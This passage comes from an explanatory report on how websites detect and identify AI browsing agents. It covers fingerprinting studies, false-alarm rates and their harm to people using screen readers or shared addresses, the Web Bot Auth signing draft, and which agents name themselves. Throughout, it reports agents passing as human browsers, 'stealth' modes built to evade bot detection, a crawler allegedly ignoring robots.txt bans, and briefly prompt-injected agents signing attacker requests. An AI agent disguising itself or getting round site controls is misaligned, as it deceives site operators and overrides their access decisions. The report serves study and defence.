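Prosopo's good result is partly due to agents refusing to solve it. Claude for Chrome refused in 20 attempts, citing rules against bypassing human-verification tests, and the researchers counted each refusal as a block. An equally capable agent from a more permissive developer might have passed.

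Cloudflare's free controls probably look worse in the study by Fayolle and colleagues than they would elsewhere. They let through even cURL, a program for fetching web pages that sends its own name with each request. The researchers found that the controls act only on traffic from known data centres, while the local tools in the study used university addresses with a good reputation. The study didn't cover Cloudflare's paid protection.

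### Recognisable but not blocked

An agent that got past a defence still left traces. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each of 1,370 visits. Using a single source of evidence, it was right 60% of the time from the IP address, 45% from the JA4 fingerprint of the TLS Client Hello, and 93% from the browser's traits. With all three, it was right 99.3% of the time. The classifier did not use typing or mouse movement, so a site could have this evidence as soon as the page loaded, whereas FP-Agent needed minutes of behaviour.

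The people and the local agents also used the same two Linux computers, so the classifier couldn't separate them just by recognising a machine. This avoids a weakness of FP-Agent. But the people were the authors, and even if the classifier recognised all 40 of their visits as human, that would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7%. One of the agents, ChatGPT Agent, identifies itself in its headers, so detecting it doesn't show that the classifier can detect undeclared agents.

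To find the most telling traits, the researchers gave each value of a trait a score for each tool. The score multiplies how consistently the tool shows the value by how rarely the other tools show it:

V-score = P(value, given this tool) × (1 − P(value, given any other tool))

ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen size of 1280×960, and no other tool did, so that value scored 1 × 1 = 1. The most common JA4 code among people using Chrome appeared in 45% of their visits and about 16% of the other tools' visits, so it scored 0.45 × (1 − 0.16), or 0.38.

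A trait's A-score is the sum of the scores for all its values. It equals the chance that a random visit by the tool and a random visit by some other tool have different values for that trait. A trait can therefore have a high A-score and still fail to separate two particular tools. JA4 scored 0.82 for people using Chrome and 0.83 for Chrome controlled by Selenium, an automation framework, although both produced the same three codes. Both scores are high because most of the other visits in the comparison had different codes. Fayolle and colleagues accept that JA4 is not sufficient to identify a tool, even when its A-score is high.

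Two of the agents, Crawl4AI and Browser Use, have a "stealth" mode meant to hide them, but it often made them easier to detect. reCAPTCHA v3 admitted both in their normal modes and blocked both in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode produced combinations of browser traits that real browsers rarely show. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses, 98% of which a reputation service listed as abusive, compared with 2% for its ordinary cloud mode. Cloudflare's free controls, however, blocked Crawl4AI in normal mode but not in stealth mode. These failures look like engineering mistakes that the makers can fix, so a site would be unwise to rely on them.

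Every agent in the study was recognisable, yet most of the defences let most of them in. This is plausibly because commercial products have to avoid blocking customers, a constraint that doesn't apply to classifiers in an experiment.

### What a 1% error rate means for a shop

In the earlier example, a shop receives a million visits, 10,000 of them from agents. If all the agent visits are undeclared, a detector that catches 99% of them flags 9,900. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 human visits, that adds another 9,900, so half of the flagged visits are human. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 990 human visits, and about nine in ten flagged visits come from agents.

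In general, suppose agents make a share p of all visits, and the detector catches a share c of agent visits and wrongly flags a share f of human visits. Agents' share of the flagged visits is then pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). When p is small, f matters much more than c. Raising the catch rate in this example from 99% to 100% would find only 100 more agents.

*FP-Inconsistent* (2024) provides a false-alarm rate from real traffic. Its rules flag browsers whose traits contradict one another. They cut the bot traffic that had evaded two existing detectors, DataDome and BotD, by 48% and 45% respectively. They passed 96.84% of real users' traffic and so wrongly flagged the other 3.16%. The table applies that rate to the shop, along with the two rates from the example. It assumes the detector catches 99% of agents, which is generous to these rules.

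| False-alarm rate | People wrongly flagged | Agents' share of flagged visits, if they make 1% of all visits | The same, if they make 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16% | 31,284 | 24% | 3% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 91% | 50% |

The last column may be more realistic for many sites today, because browsing agents still make up very little of the traffic that security firms measure.

A perfect catch rate can be worthless. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, a detector that used a single behavioural feature caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent.

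The harm from these errors depends on what the shop does with flagged visitors. If it blocks them, a 1% false-alarm rate means turning away one customer for each agent stopped, and a 0.1% rate means turning away one customer for every ten agents. Few shops would accept the 1% rate unless the agents were doing serious damage. Asking flagged visitors to confirm an order does much less harm, since most customers will confirm and carry on.

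The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people. A 1% rate could mean that the software flags everyone once in a hundred visits, or that it flags one person in a hundred on every visit. The second is more likely when a detector relies on the device or the connection, because these change little between visits. The same person may then have trouble at every site that uses that detector.

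### Who gets mistaken for a bot

The best evidence on detection outside the laboratory concerns people who share an IP address. Internet providers and mobile carriers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address because the older IPv4 addresses have run out. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed found that websites on Cloudflare's network limit traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others. Yet a smaller share of requests from shared addresses looked automated, 7% on average against 13.1% for other addresses. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia depends on shared addresses, and customers usually don't know they are sharing one.

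Giotsas and Fayed found no such bias in Cloudflare's own bot detection. They think the likely cause is the rules that individual sites set, which treat an address as if it belonged to one person. The same assumption affects users of VPNs, which route many customers' traffic through a few addresses. The threefold figure doesn't cover VPN users, and it doesn't measure mistakes about AI agents in particular.

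*FP-Inconsistent* reports that its rules caused no false alarms with most privacy tools, even though a browser that hides or alters its traits to prevent tracking seems easy to confuse with a disguised bot. That result covers only one method, and a site can make any method stricter. Kasada, which sells bot protection, warns in *Privacy vs. Security* that more aggressive rules produce more false alarms because the software has to decide about visitors whose risk is unclear.

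People who use assistive technology have complained about these tests the longest. In a 2023–2024 survey by WebAIM, a web-accessibility organisation, screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) notes that CAPTCHAs have ranked at or near the top for more than a decade.

Invisible scoring removes the puzzle, but Friendly Captcha's *reCAPTCHA Accessibility* says that Google's scoring can block people whose assistive technology makes their browsing look suspicious, without showing them an error message. Friendly Captcha competes with Google and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) proposes a test that classifies any pasted answer as a bot's, even if the answer is right, and fails anyone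 whose typing is too regular. Its human trial had 15 volunteers. A person whose software pastes text would fail this test every time. Pasting was also among the strongest signals in FP-Agent.

There is good evidence that older tests burden people who use assistive technology, and it is reasonable to suspect that agent detectors will too. But none of the main detection experiments (FP-Agent, MARK, and Fayolle and colleagues' study) gives a separate false-alarm rate for these users, so there is no measurement to confirm this.

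The QR-code test also causes problems for owners of some Android phones. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that phones without Google Play Services, a package of Google's background software, fail the test by default. Their owners aren't locked out altogether, because Google offers picture and sound puzzles to people who can't complete the test. But these are the kind of puzzles that screen-reader users object to and that language models are learning to solve.

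Mistaking a person for an agent is usually worse than missing an agent. A site that wrongly admits a shopping agent may lose an advertising view, but a person who is wrongly refused may need to reach a bank or a public service and have no other way in. Because that person isn't using an agent, they can't fix the problem by switching one off.

### Will agents come to move like people?

The behavioural signals in FP-Agent and MARK are side effects of how a harness operates a browser, and agents can work without them. Whether the signals last depends on how hard they are to remove and who wants to remove them.

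Choudhary and colleagues tested several levels of disguise, up to replaying real people's recorded mouse movements. Their classifiers caught all 1,274 disguised sessions because the traces came from the browser-control software, not the pointer's path. But every session used the same control tool, and the researchers expect that agents operating a computer in other ways would probably escape detection. None of the agents in FP-Agent moved the pointer across the page, so the study can't show whether its classifier would recognise one that did. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* notes that FP-Agent's features leave out the pointer's speed and acceleration, which might help tell such an agent from a person.

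Agent makers have a reason to evade detection, since customers won't pay for an agent that shops turn away. Browser Use and Crawl4AI advertise their ability to get past bot detection. But imitating a person takes time. The students in FP-Agent averaged 120 milliseconds between keys. At that speed, a 200-character message takes 24 seconds to type, while an agent can paste it at once. This deters some makers more than others, because a delay that is a nuisance for one user is a real expense for a company running millions of sessions.

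For a large company, the legal risk probably matters more. Perplexity can say that small browsers commonly send Chrome's user-agent string, but explaining to a judge why a shopping assistant imitates the tremor of a human hand would be much harder. Some developers also train or instruct their models not to defeat human-verification tests, as Claude for Chrome's refusals show.

Shops can reduce the incentive to disguise agents by admitting the ones they recognise. Google's Fraud Defense service lets a site admit some agents and block others. Zhen cites a projection from Shopify that AI shopping assistants will raise the average order value by 25%. Google and Shopify both profit from online shopping, so the figure deserves some caution, but a shop that expected even half that increase would hesitate to block every agent.

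As agents behave more like people, a detector can keep catching the same share of them only by wrongly flagging more people, starting with those whose behaviour is unusual. This gives sites their own reason to stop competing at some point. Some signals may also disappear as a side effect of other changes, for example if makers add random delays to hide which model an agent uses.

Agents from well-known companies will probably stay fairly easy to recognise as long as recognition doesn't usually get them blocked. Fraudsters, and makers of tools marketed for getting past defences, will probably put effort into imitation. Detection would then work best on the agents that sites have least reason to fear. Fayolle and colleagues note that agents still cost more to run than simple scrapers, which limits large-scale use, but they expect the gap to narrow.

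### What websites could measure

Existing field data can't show how well detection works on live traffic. *Him of Many Faces* studied billions of fingerprints from 14 major commercial websites, but a security company's detection system supplied the labels, so the study couldn't count the bots that system missed or the people it wrongly flagged. Fayolle and colleagues left their sites open for about three months without sending any visitors of their own, and found no visits that clearly matched any of the six agents. This is weak evidence about how common agents are, because the sites were unadvertised pages about clocks and hardly anyone would send an agent there. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* mentions a benchmark, Stealth Bench, that records when live sites block agents, but the benchmark doesn't identify which signal led to the block or independently check that an agent completed its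 task.

A large shop could run a better test by using a detector for several months, recording its verdicts but letting every visitor through. It would need a separate way to know whether each visit came from a person or an agent. Agent makers could, with their users' consent, give an independent research team the times of a sample of their agents' visits. The team could withhold the list until the detector's verdicts were final. To get visits known to be human, the shop could recruit customers who agree to shop by hand during the trial.

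Those customers should include many people who use shared mobile addresses, VPNs, privacy browsers, screen readers or dictation. The shop would have to ask them, because a website generally can't tell whether a visitor is using a screen reader. The number of visits needed is manageable. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of visits overall but 1% of visits by screen-reader users, then 1,000 visits by screen-reader users should produce about ten false alarms instead of one. The visits would have to come from many different people, since one person's unusual set-up could produce all ten.

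A second stage could measure the harm. The shop would ask a random half of the flagged visitors to confirm that they are human, leave the other half alone, and compare how many in each half finished their purchase. No laboratory study can measure that difference, and a shop needs it to decide how many false alarms to accept.

The companies best placed to run such a trial sell bot detection and have little commercial reason to publish their mistakes. However, the finding that sites limit shared addresses three times as often came from Cloudflare's researchers, who used the company's own logs.

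## What a signed request proves

Detection is for agents that don't identify themselves. When a request does name a trusted agent, it may still come from a hostile bot using that name.

Web Bot Auth would make an agent's name much harder to fake. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key on the operator's domain. The current IETF draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), adapts an existing web message-signing standard for bots and agents.

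### How an agent signs a request

The operator first generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a file on its website, at an address ending in "/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory". Because this path is the same on every domain, a site can find the key of an operator it has never dealt with.

The agent then adds three headers to each request. The invented example below follows the draft's format. In it, an agent from agent.example opens a page about a kettle at shop.example. Dots replace most of the two long codes.

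```
GET /kettles/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126700;
    keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB7x...:
```

| Part | What it means |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The domain where the shop can find the operator's public key |
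| @method, @authority, @path | The signature covers the type of request (GET), the site's name and the page |
| "signature-agent" | The signature also covers the operator's address |
| created, expires | The signature is valid from 12:00 to 12:05 UTC on 1 December 2026 (computers count the seconds since 1970) |
| keyid | A hash of the public key, which tells the shop which key to use |
| tag | The signature is for Web Bot Auth, not for some other use of the key |
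| Signature | The signature itself |

The shop checks the request in four steps:

1. It downloads the public keys from agent.example, or uses a copy saved from an earlier visit.
2. It picks the key that matches the keyid.
3. It confirms that the signature has not expired and that the tag is correct.
4. It rebuilds the text that the agent signed and tests the signature against it.

The agent signs a short list containing the method, the site's name, the page, the operator's address and the settings from the Signature-Input header. It builds the list from the request it sends, and the shop rebuilds it from the request it receives. The signature passes only if the two lists are identical.

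Sometimes a shop can't finish the check, for example because agent.example is offline and the shop has no saved copy of its keys. Meunier and Major advise sites to label such a request "unverified" rather than "invalid", because an outage is not evidence of forgery.

An operator can change keys by publishing the new key beside the old one and deleting the old one later. The shop recognises the operator by its address, so the agent keeps its reputation.

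### Altered, copied and redirected requests

If a program between the agent and the shop changes the page to /kettles/99, the shop's list no longer matches the agent's, and the check fails. Changing the expiry time also breaks the signature.

A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. The draft requires it to cover only the site's name and the operator's address. Anyone who obtained a request with only this minimum signed could reuse the signature for any page or action on that site until it expired. Even the fuller signature in the example doesn't cover the body of a request, which is where an order form usually puts the quantity and delivery address. An agent can protect the body by including a hash of it among the signed parts. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most bots only read pages. That is sensible for crawlers, but a shopping agent should probably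 cover the body whenever it places an order.

Someone who finds the kettle request in a badly protected log file can reuse it until 12:05, though only to fetch the same page. To prevent reuse, the agent can include a nonce, a random value used only once, and the shop can refuse any nonce it has already seen. The draft doesn't require this. A large shop would need all its servers to share one list of used nonces, because otherwise a copy might reach a server that had not seen the original.

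The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which is a long time if the site doesn't check nonces. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, reproduces a real request from ChatGPT's agent. The request's signature lasted exactly one hour, included a nonce, and covered the method and page. For agents in the payment networks' own schemes, Mastercard tells merchants to refuse any signature that lasts more than eight minutes.

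A copy of the request fails verification at another site, because the signed list contains the name shop.example and the other site uses its own name when it checks the signature. A dishonest shop therefore can't reuse an agent's signed request to impersonate the agent elsewhere.

An attacker can still forge an identity if a site checks signatures carelessly. The attacker could sign with its own key but give agent.example as its address. If the site had saved the attacker's key from an earlier visit and looked keys up by keyid alone, it would accept the signature and attribute the visit to agent.example. The site would not contact the real operator's server, so the operator would never find out. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key with the address where it was published.

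### Comparison with older methods

| Method | What the site checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name in the header | Anyone can copy it |
| Published IP ranges | Whether the visitor's address is on the operator's list | Lists go stale, and customers of one cloud platform share addresses |
| Reverse DNS | Which domain name belongs to the address, and whether that name points back to it | The lookups are slow, and the operator needs control over the address's records |
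| Web Bot Auth | A signature, using a key from the operator's domain | The operator has to keep a key secret |

The older methods, apart from the user-agent string, depend on where the agent runs. An operator can buy its own block of IP addresses, but Meunier and Major note that this is expensive and that a block may come with a previous owner's bad reputation. A signature works from any machine and can also distinguish between customers of the same platform. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud browser service, AgentCore Browser, plans to move from one signing key to a key for each business customer, so that a site could block one customer without blocking the rest.

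Signing also lets an agent identify itself in the signature instead of the user-agent string. It can then keep Chrome's string so that sites send it a working page.

### Agent cards

A domain name alone doesn't tell a site what an agent is for or whom to call when it misbehaves. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators publish an "agent card", a short file that a site's software can read. It can contain:

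- a name, a logo, a web page and contact addresses
- the name the bot looks for in robots.txt, and which of the file's instructions it follows
- whether a user's request or an automatic schedule triggers its visits
- what it does with the data it collects
- how many requests a site should expect, for example 10 a second on average and 100 at most

In the earlier example, an agent kept booking and cancelling a hotel's rooms. The hotel could use the card to find the operator's support address. But the card describes a whole service, whereas Chan and colleagues wanted an ID for each running instance. The hotel would therefore have to give the operator the booking times so that the operator could find the right session in its logs.

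The format also suits crawlers better than shopping agents. The "purpose" field describes how collected data will be used, and no field covers whether an agent can spend money. The "trigger" field has only two values, "fetcher" for requests a user initiated and "crawler" for autonomous scanning. Neither value fits well for an agent that buys a kettle overnight when the price drops.

Operators write their own cards, and nearly every field is optional. A fraudster can put a well-known company's name and logo on a card, so a careful site would check the domain before relying on the rest of the card.

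### Visa's and Mastercard's approved agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth by adding a check on the agent itself (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*). A company registers its shopping agent with the payment network, which lists the agent's public key in its own directory. A shop therefore looks up the key with Visa or Mastercard instead of at the operator's domain, and a valid signature shows that the network has approved the agent.

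Mastercard says that before approving an agent, the networks check that it confirms the customer's identity, gets explicit permission to buy, records the customer's instructions accurately, follows privacy rules and never handles the real card number. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says merchants will be able to recognise "Visa-approved" agents.

Visa's agents use the tag agent-browser-auth while they look at products and the tag agent-payer-auth when they pay. A shop can open its catalogue to agents with the first tag and accept orders only with the second. VentureBeat reports that an agent can also send data showing whether its customer already has an account with the shop.

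Approval shows that an agent passed a review, which is more than an ordinary signature shows, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular order is right. Mastercard tells merchants to keep their usual fraud checks.

These schemes already differ from the IETF draft, which requires the tag "web-bot-auth" on every signature. Mastercard's guide also contradicts itself. Its sample request is valid for an hour, although its checklist tells merchants to block anything over eight minutes. Its sample code accepts Visa's two tags but rejects Mastercard's own, so a merchant who copied it would turn away agents that Mastercard had approved.

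### What a valid signature doesn't show

A signature helps a site identify a visitor at two of the five levels. It points to an operator, through the domain, and to a product, if the operator follows the draft's advice to use separate keys and directories for separate agents. It doesn't identify the model, the user's account or the person.

A valid signature is limited evidence even of who operates the agent, because it shows only that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the request. A fraudster can register a domain with a respectable-sounding name, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. If sites block that domain, the fraudster can register another. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

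A signature also does not show that the user agreed to what the agent is doing. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection signs requests made on the attacker's instructions just as it signs those made on the user's. A request can carry two signatures, for instance one from a customer's agent and one from the company whose remote browser the agent uses. The second signature can show that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the company to forward it. Other proposals deal with how a user delegates authority to an agent.

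Meunier and Major write that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person or a bot, or whether it is hiding anything. The protocol therefore doesn't help a site find undeclared agents, and the working group's charter explicitly excludes that task.

### Local agents and stolen keys

A cloud agent's operator can keep the private key on its own servers, but if a local agent's maker put the key inside the program, a skilled user could extract it. Any scraper with the key could then sign requests as that maker.

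The maker could instead keep the key on its servers and have each copy of the agent get a signature from them before sending each request. This is fairly practical for an agent like Comet, which already contacts Perplexity's servers for instructions on what to do next. But the maker would learn the name of every site the agent visited, and the address of every page if the signature covered that too. The maker would also need to limit how many signatures each user could request, or someone could use an ordinary account to sign a scraper's traffic.

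Another option is to give each installation its own key. Every site could then recognise a particular user's agent, and sites could share their records of it. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person makes that person easy to track.

An open-source agent may have no company behind it to do either. In *The age of agents*, Lee announced Cloudflare's first group of "signed agents" in August 2025. It included Goose, an open-source tool designed to run locally, but Lee doesn't explain where a copy on someone's laptop would keep its key. Web Bot Auth is thus easiest to use for cloud agents, which are also easier to recognise without it.

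Keys can also leak from an operator's servers. The operator should then delete the public key from its directory, but it has no way to alert sites that saved a copy. In the draft's sample directory, sites may keep their copies for a day. They could therefore accept a thief's signatures for up to 24 hours after the operator deleted the key, in addition to the time it took to notice the theft. Shorter storage times would reduce the danger, but sites would have to fetch keys more often and would be more likely to lack a valid copy during an outage.

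### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone with a domain can sign requests, but a signature from an unfamiliar domain gives a shop little reason to admit an agent. Somebody has to decide which domains to trust, and critics fear that large sites and a few intermediaries will use that power against rivals and newcomers.

The working group's *DRAFT Charter* addressed this risk by requiring that the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of bots. The charter that the IETF approved, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, is milder. It requires the group to consider the burden on bots and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". It also excludes tracking or assigning reputation, so the standard won't settle who deserves trust.

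The minutes of a November 2025 meeting in Montréal (IETF, 2025) record Daniel Gillmor's worry about a Consumer Reports bot that has to identify itself when it checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. Gillmor thought that bots and sites would continue their cat-and-mouse game anyway, so the protocol's main effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper called identity a poor proxy for behaviour, and worried more about well-meaning independent bots with little money than about commercial ones. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

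Critics outside the meeting worry about money and competition. EFF argued in June 2026 that sites could admit only preapproved bots and charge for approval, which would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay. In *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot Auth Implications*, McKenna (2025) predicts that sites will block their "opponents", and gives Walmart and Amazon as an example. McKenna runs Sequentum, a web-data company, and so has a commercial interest in keeping sites open to bots.

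The protocol's supporters reply that it has no central list. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare said at the group's first meeting that the work shouldn't make it harder to introduce new bots, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF*. In Montréal, Thibault Meunier, who co-wrote the draft, said one aim was to get bots fair access. Cloudflare has proposed a simple format that anyone could use to publish a list of trusted agents, as volunteers already do with IP addresses. A university could maintain a list of research bots, for example, and a site could combine it with other lists.

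This is a good answer to the claim that the protocol itself needs a gatekeeper, but it is less convincing about what sites will do. Few shop owners will investigate thousands of domains, so most will probably accept the list that comes with their protection service. Cloudflare already has one, and Lee explains that an operator must fill in a form and follow Cloudflare's policy to join its signed agents. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, approves of signed requests but objects that this design makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp". Nottingham conceded in Montréal that reputation could build up around established bots and lead to centralisation.

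Reliable signatures also make it safer for a site to block other bots. Today, a shop that admits any visitor calling itself Google's crawler also admits scrapers that copy the name. Once the shop can verify the name, it can refuse all other bots without disappearing from search results. But the burden would fall mostly on honest newcomers. A small archive's crawler might be refused even if it gave its real name, while an undeclared agent that passed for a person would still get in.

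The size of that burden depends on how sites treat unsigned and unlisted bots. Meunier and Major write that their protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Mastercard likewise tells merchants in its guide not to block an agent just because it lacks a payment network's approval, since customers may run their own open-source agents. But the guide also lists blocking as an option for unsigned requests. Fourez (2025) goes further in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, presenting Mastercard's framework as a way to admit approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic".

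The working group is also considering the anonymous vetting scheme from Rescorla and Barnes. The agenda for its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) set aside 40 minutes for each proposal. Anonymity would make it harder for a site to single out a competitor, but somebody would still have to decide which bots pass.

### An unfinished standard

The IETF approved the group's charter on 23 October 2025. It gave the group until the end of April 2026 to send the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, one specification for authenticating bots and another for providing information about them. Advice on running the system was due by the end of August.

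The group missed all three. The history of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted the signature draft only on 1 September 2026 and had not yet sent it to the steering group. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless it is updated. The agent card was still a proposal from three individuals in June, when they published a version due to expire on 12 December.

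Companies began using the protocol long before this. The ChatGPT request in Mastercard's guide dates from August 2025 and gives the operator's address in a format that the draft has since replaced. Sites may still accept the old format, but the draft no longer lets agents send it.

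## Do agents identify themselves, and how are they treated when they do?

As of late 2026, the fetchers and cloud agents of the large AI companies mostly identify themselves to websites by name, while agents in the user's own browser mostly look like Chrome. The two big exceptions are Meta's Muse, which runs in the cloud but seldom identifies itself, and the fetcher behind xAI's chatbot, Grok, which presents itself as an ordinary browser.

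| Product | What a website receives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's fetcher | The name ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's documentation, outside test |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | A signature from chatgpt.com | OpenAI's documentation, outside test |
| Google-Agent | Its name, and a signature on some requests | Google's documentation |
| Claude's fetcher | The name Claude-User | Anthropic's documentation, outside test |
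| Perplexity's fetcher | The name Perplexity-User | Perplexity's documentation |
| Comet | A user-agent string like Chrome's | Both sides' statements in the Amazon dispute |
| Muse's browser | Usually no name; a signature on a few requests since October | Outside tests |
| Grok's fetcher | A browser's user-agent string | Outside test |

OpenAI was early to sign its agent's requests, starting on 25 July 2025 according to DataDome. Soon afterwards, the developer Simon Willison noticed that ChatGPT's agent sent Chrome's user-agent string along with a header naming chatgpt.com, so a site that read only the string would have mistaken it for a person's browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, its current cloud browser signs requests in the same way. Rijo reports that Google calls its own signing experimental and tells sites to keep relying on IP addresses and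 reverse DNS.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) gave each AI service web addresses containing its own tag, so they could tell which service had sent a request whatever name it used. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers used their real names. xAI's sent a Mac browser's user-agent string and typically made six requests for each question. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 IP addresses, and in a sample of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, 62 came from internet or phone providers. A site would therefore struggle to block this fetcher by name or address. The researchers reached it through a service for developers, so these figures don't cover the consumer version of Grok.

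*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, including business platforms and chat assistants. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. Only seven had published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges, which a site needs to verify them. An agent can identify itself even if its maker doesn't document it, so these numbers may understate how many do. Browser Use advertised that its agent browses "like a human."

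### Muse begins to sign

Tom Loosemore runs WhenIsBins, a website that tells British households when the council will collect their rubbish. In *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, Loosemore (2026) reports that a friend in the United States asked Muse to look up a collection date. Muse opened the site in a browser and did not identify itself as an AI agent.

*How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a longer test that Loosemore ran in October. None of the five browser sessions it covers carried an agent's name or a signature. They arrived through home and mobile networks in Southern California, although Loosemore was in Britain. In DataDome's much larger sample, nearly all of Muse's requests came from cloud networks, but DataDome could count only the visits it recognised as Muse.

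When Loosemore let Muse choose how to find the date, Muse skipped the browser every time and used the site's API, an interface meant for programs. The API's guide includes a request for agents to name themselves in a header, and Muse did. Ordinary web pages have no such request. The evidence is one person's experience with one account over three days, but it suggests that Muse will sometimes identify itself if a site has a place for it to do so.

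Meta then began signing some requests. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on requests from Muse and one of Meta's crawlers starting around 12 October. Meta had not announced the change, and at the end of the month its crawler documentation mentioned neither Muse nor signatures. Segura sees only traffic to DataDome's customers and gave no count beyond "a relatively small number". He also said that sites still need fingerprinting, which DataDome sells.

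Muse's choices matter a great deal because it sent most of the AI agent requests that HUMAN Security saw in one month (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*). If other sites get a similar mix, most requests from recognised agents still arrive without a name the site can verify.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding its crawlers' identity. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

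Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity obeyed robots.txt by registering several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It gave each one a robots.txt file banning all bots, then asked Perplexity's chatbot about the sites, and the chatbot answered with details from the pages. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, a second crawler arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare estimated that this crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared fetcher. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, its fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler.

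A Perplexity spokesperson called the accusation a sales pitch and denied that the crawler was Perplexity's. The company later wrote that Cloudflare had probably mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud-browser service, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it isn't crawling, so crawler rules should not apply.

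The experiment is stronger evidence than the traffic estimate. Hardly anyone else knew the new domains existed, so something acting for Perplexity probably fetched them. The estimate of millions of requests depends on Cloudflare correctly tracing ordinary-looking Chrome traffic to one company, which outsiders can't check. But even Perplexity says it sends some requests through another company's browsers.

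### Declared bots and robots.txt

A bot can identify itself correctly and still ignore a site's instructions. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude-User was the only fetcher that requested robots.txt, and it did so within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never did, although Cloudflare had seen it request the file a year earlier. In the meantime, OpenAI had dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt for these visits.

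The researchers' robots.txt allowed every bot, so the test could show which bots requested the file but not whether they would have obeyed a ban. A fetcher that doesn't request the file has little way to obey a ban, though OpenAI could in principle check a copy collected by another of its crawlers. The researchers also tested ten consumer chat apps. One requested robots.txt before its first page, five did not, and the other four gave an unclear result or never fetched a page.

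An overloaded server can also send a "Retry-After" header to specify how long visitors should wait before trying again, but none of the fetchers acted on it.

Evidence on AI crawlers is mixed too. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Kim and colleagues, who found that compliance among self-declared bots depended on the bot and on the file's instructions.

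A site can single out an agent in robots.txt only by its user-agent name, even if the agent obeys the file. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to list. Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead. Other AI bots do have names, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) had to combine four sources to compile 63 of them.

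### What sites do with agents they recognise

Businesses have not settled on one policy for AI agents. *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) describes three businesses that each responded to agents differently in October.

From the outside, Amazon appears to block agents even when they can prove who they are. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026) cites GeekWire's report that Amazon had moved to restrict Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents before it blocked Muse on 20 September. By then, OpenAI had been signing its agent's requests for over a year. In October, a user of xAI's shopping agent, Grok Bot, reported getting the same notice from Amazon as Muse's users.

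Smaller sites often let their protection service decide whether to admit agents. Cloudflare's new defaults, in force since 15 September for newly added domains, block agents on pages with ads and allow them elsewhere. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, the block covers verified bots that act as agents, plus some unverified ones. Verified bots used to get in by default. Lee and Becker explain that verification now only makes a bot eligible for access, and the site's setting for that category of bot determines whether it gets in.

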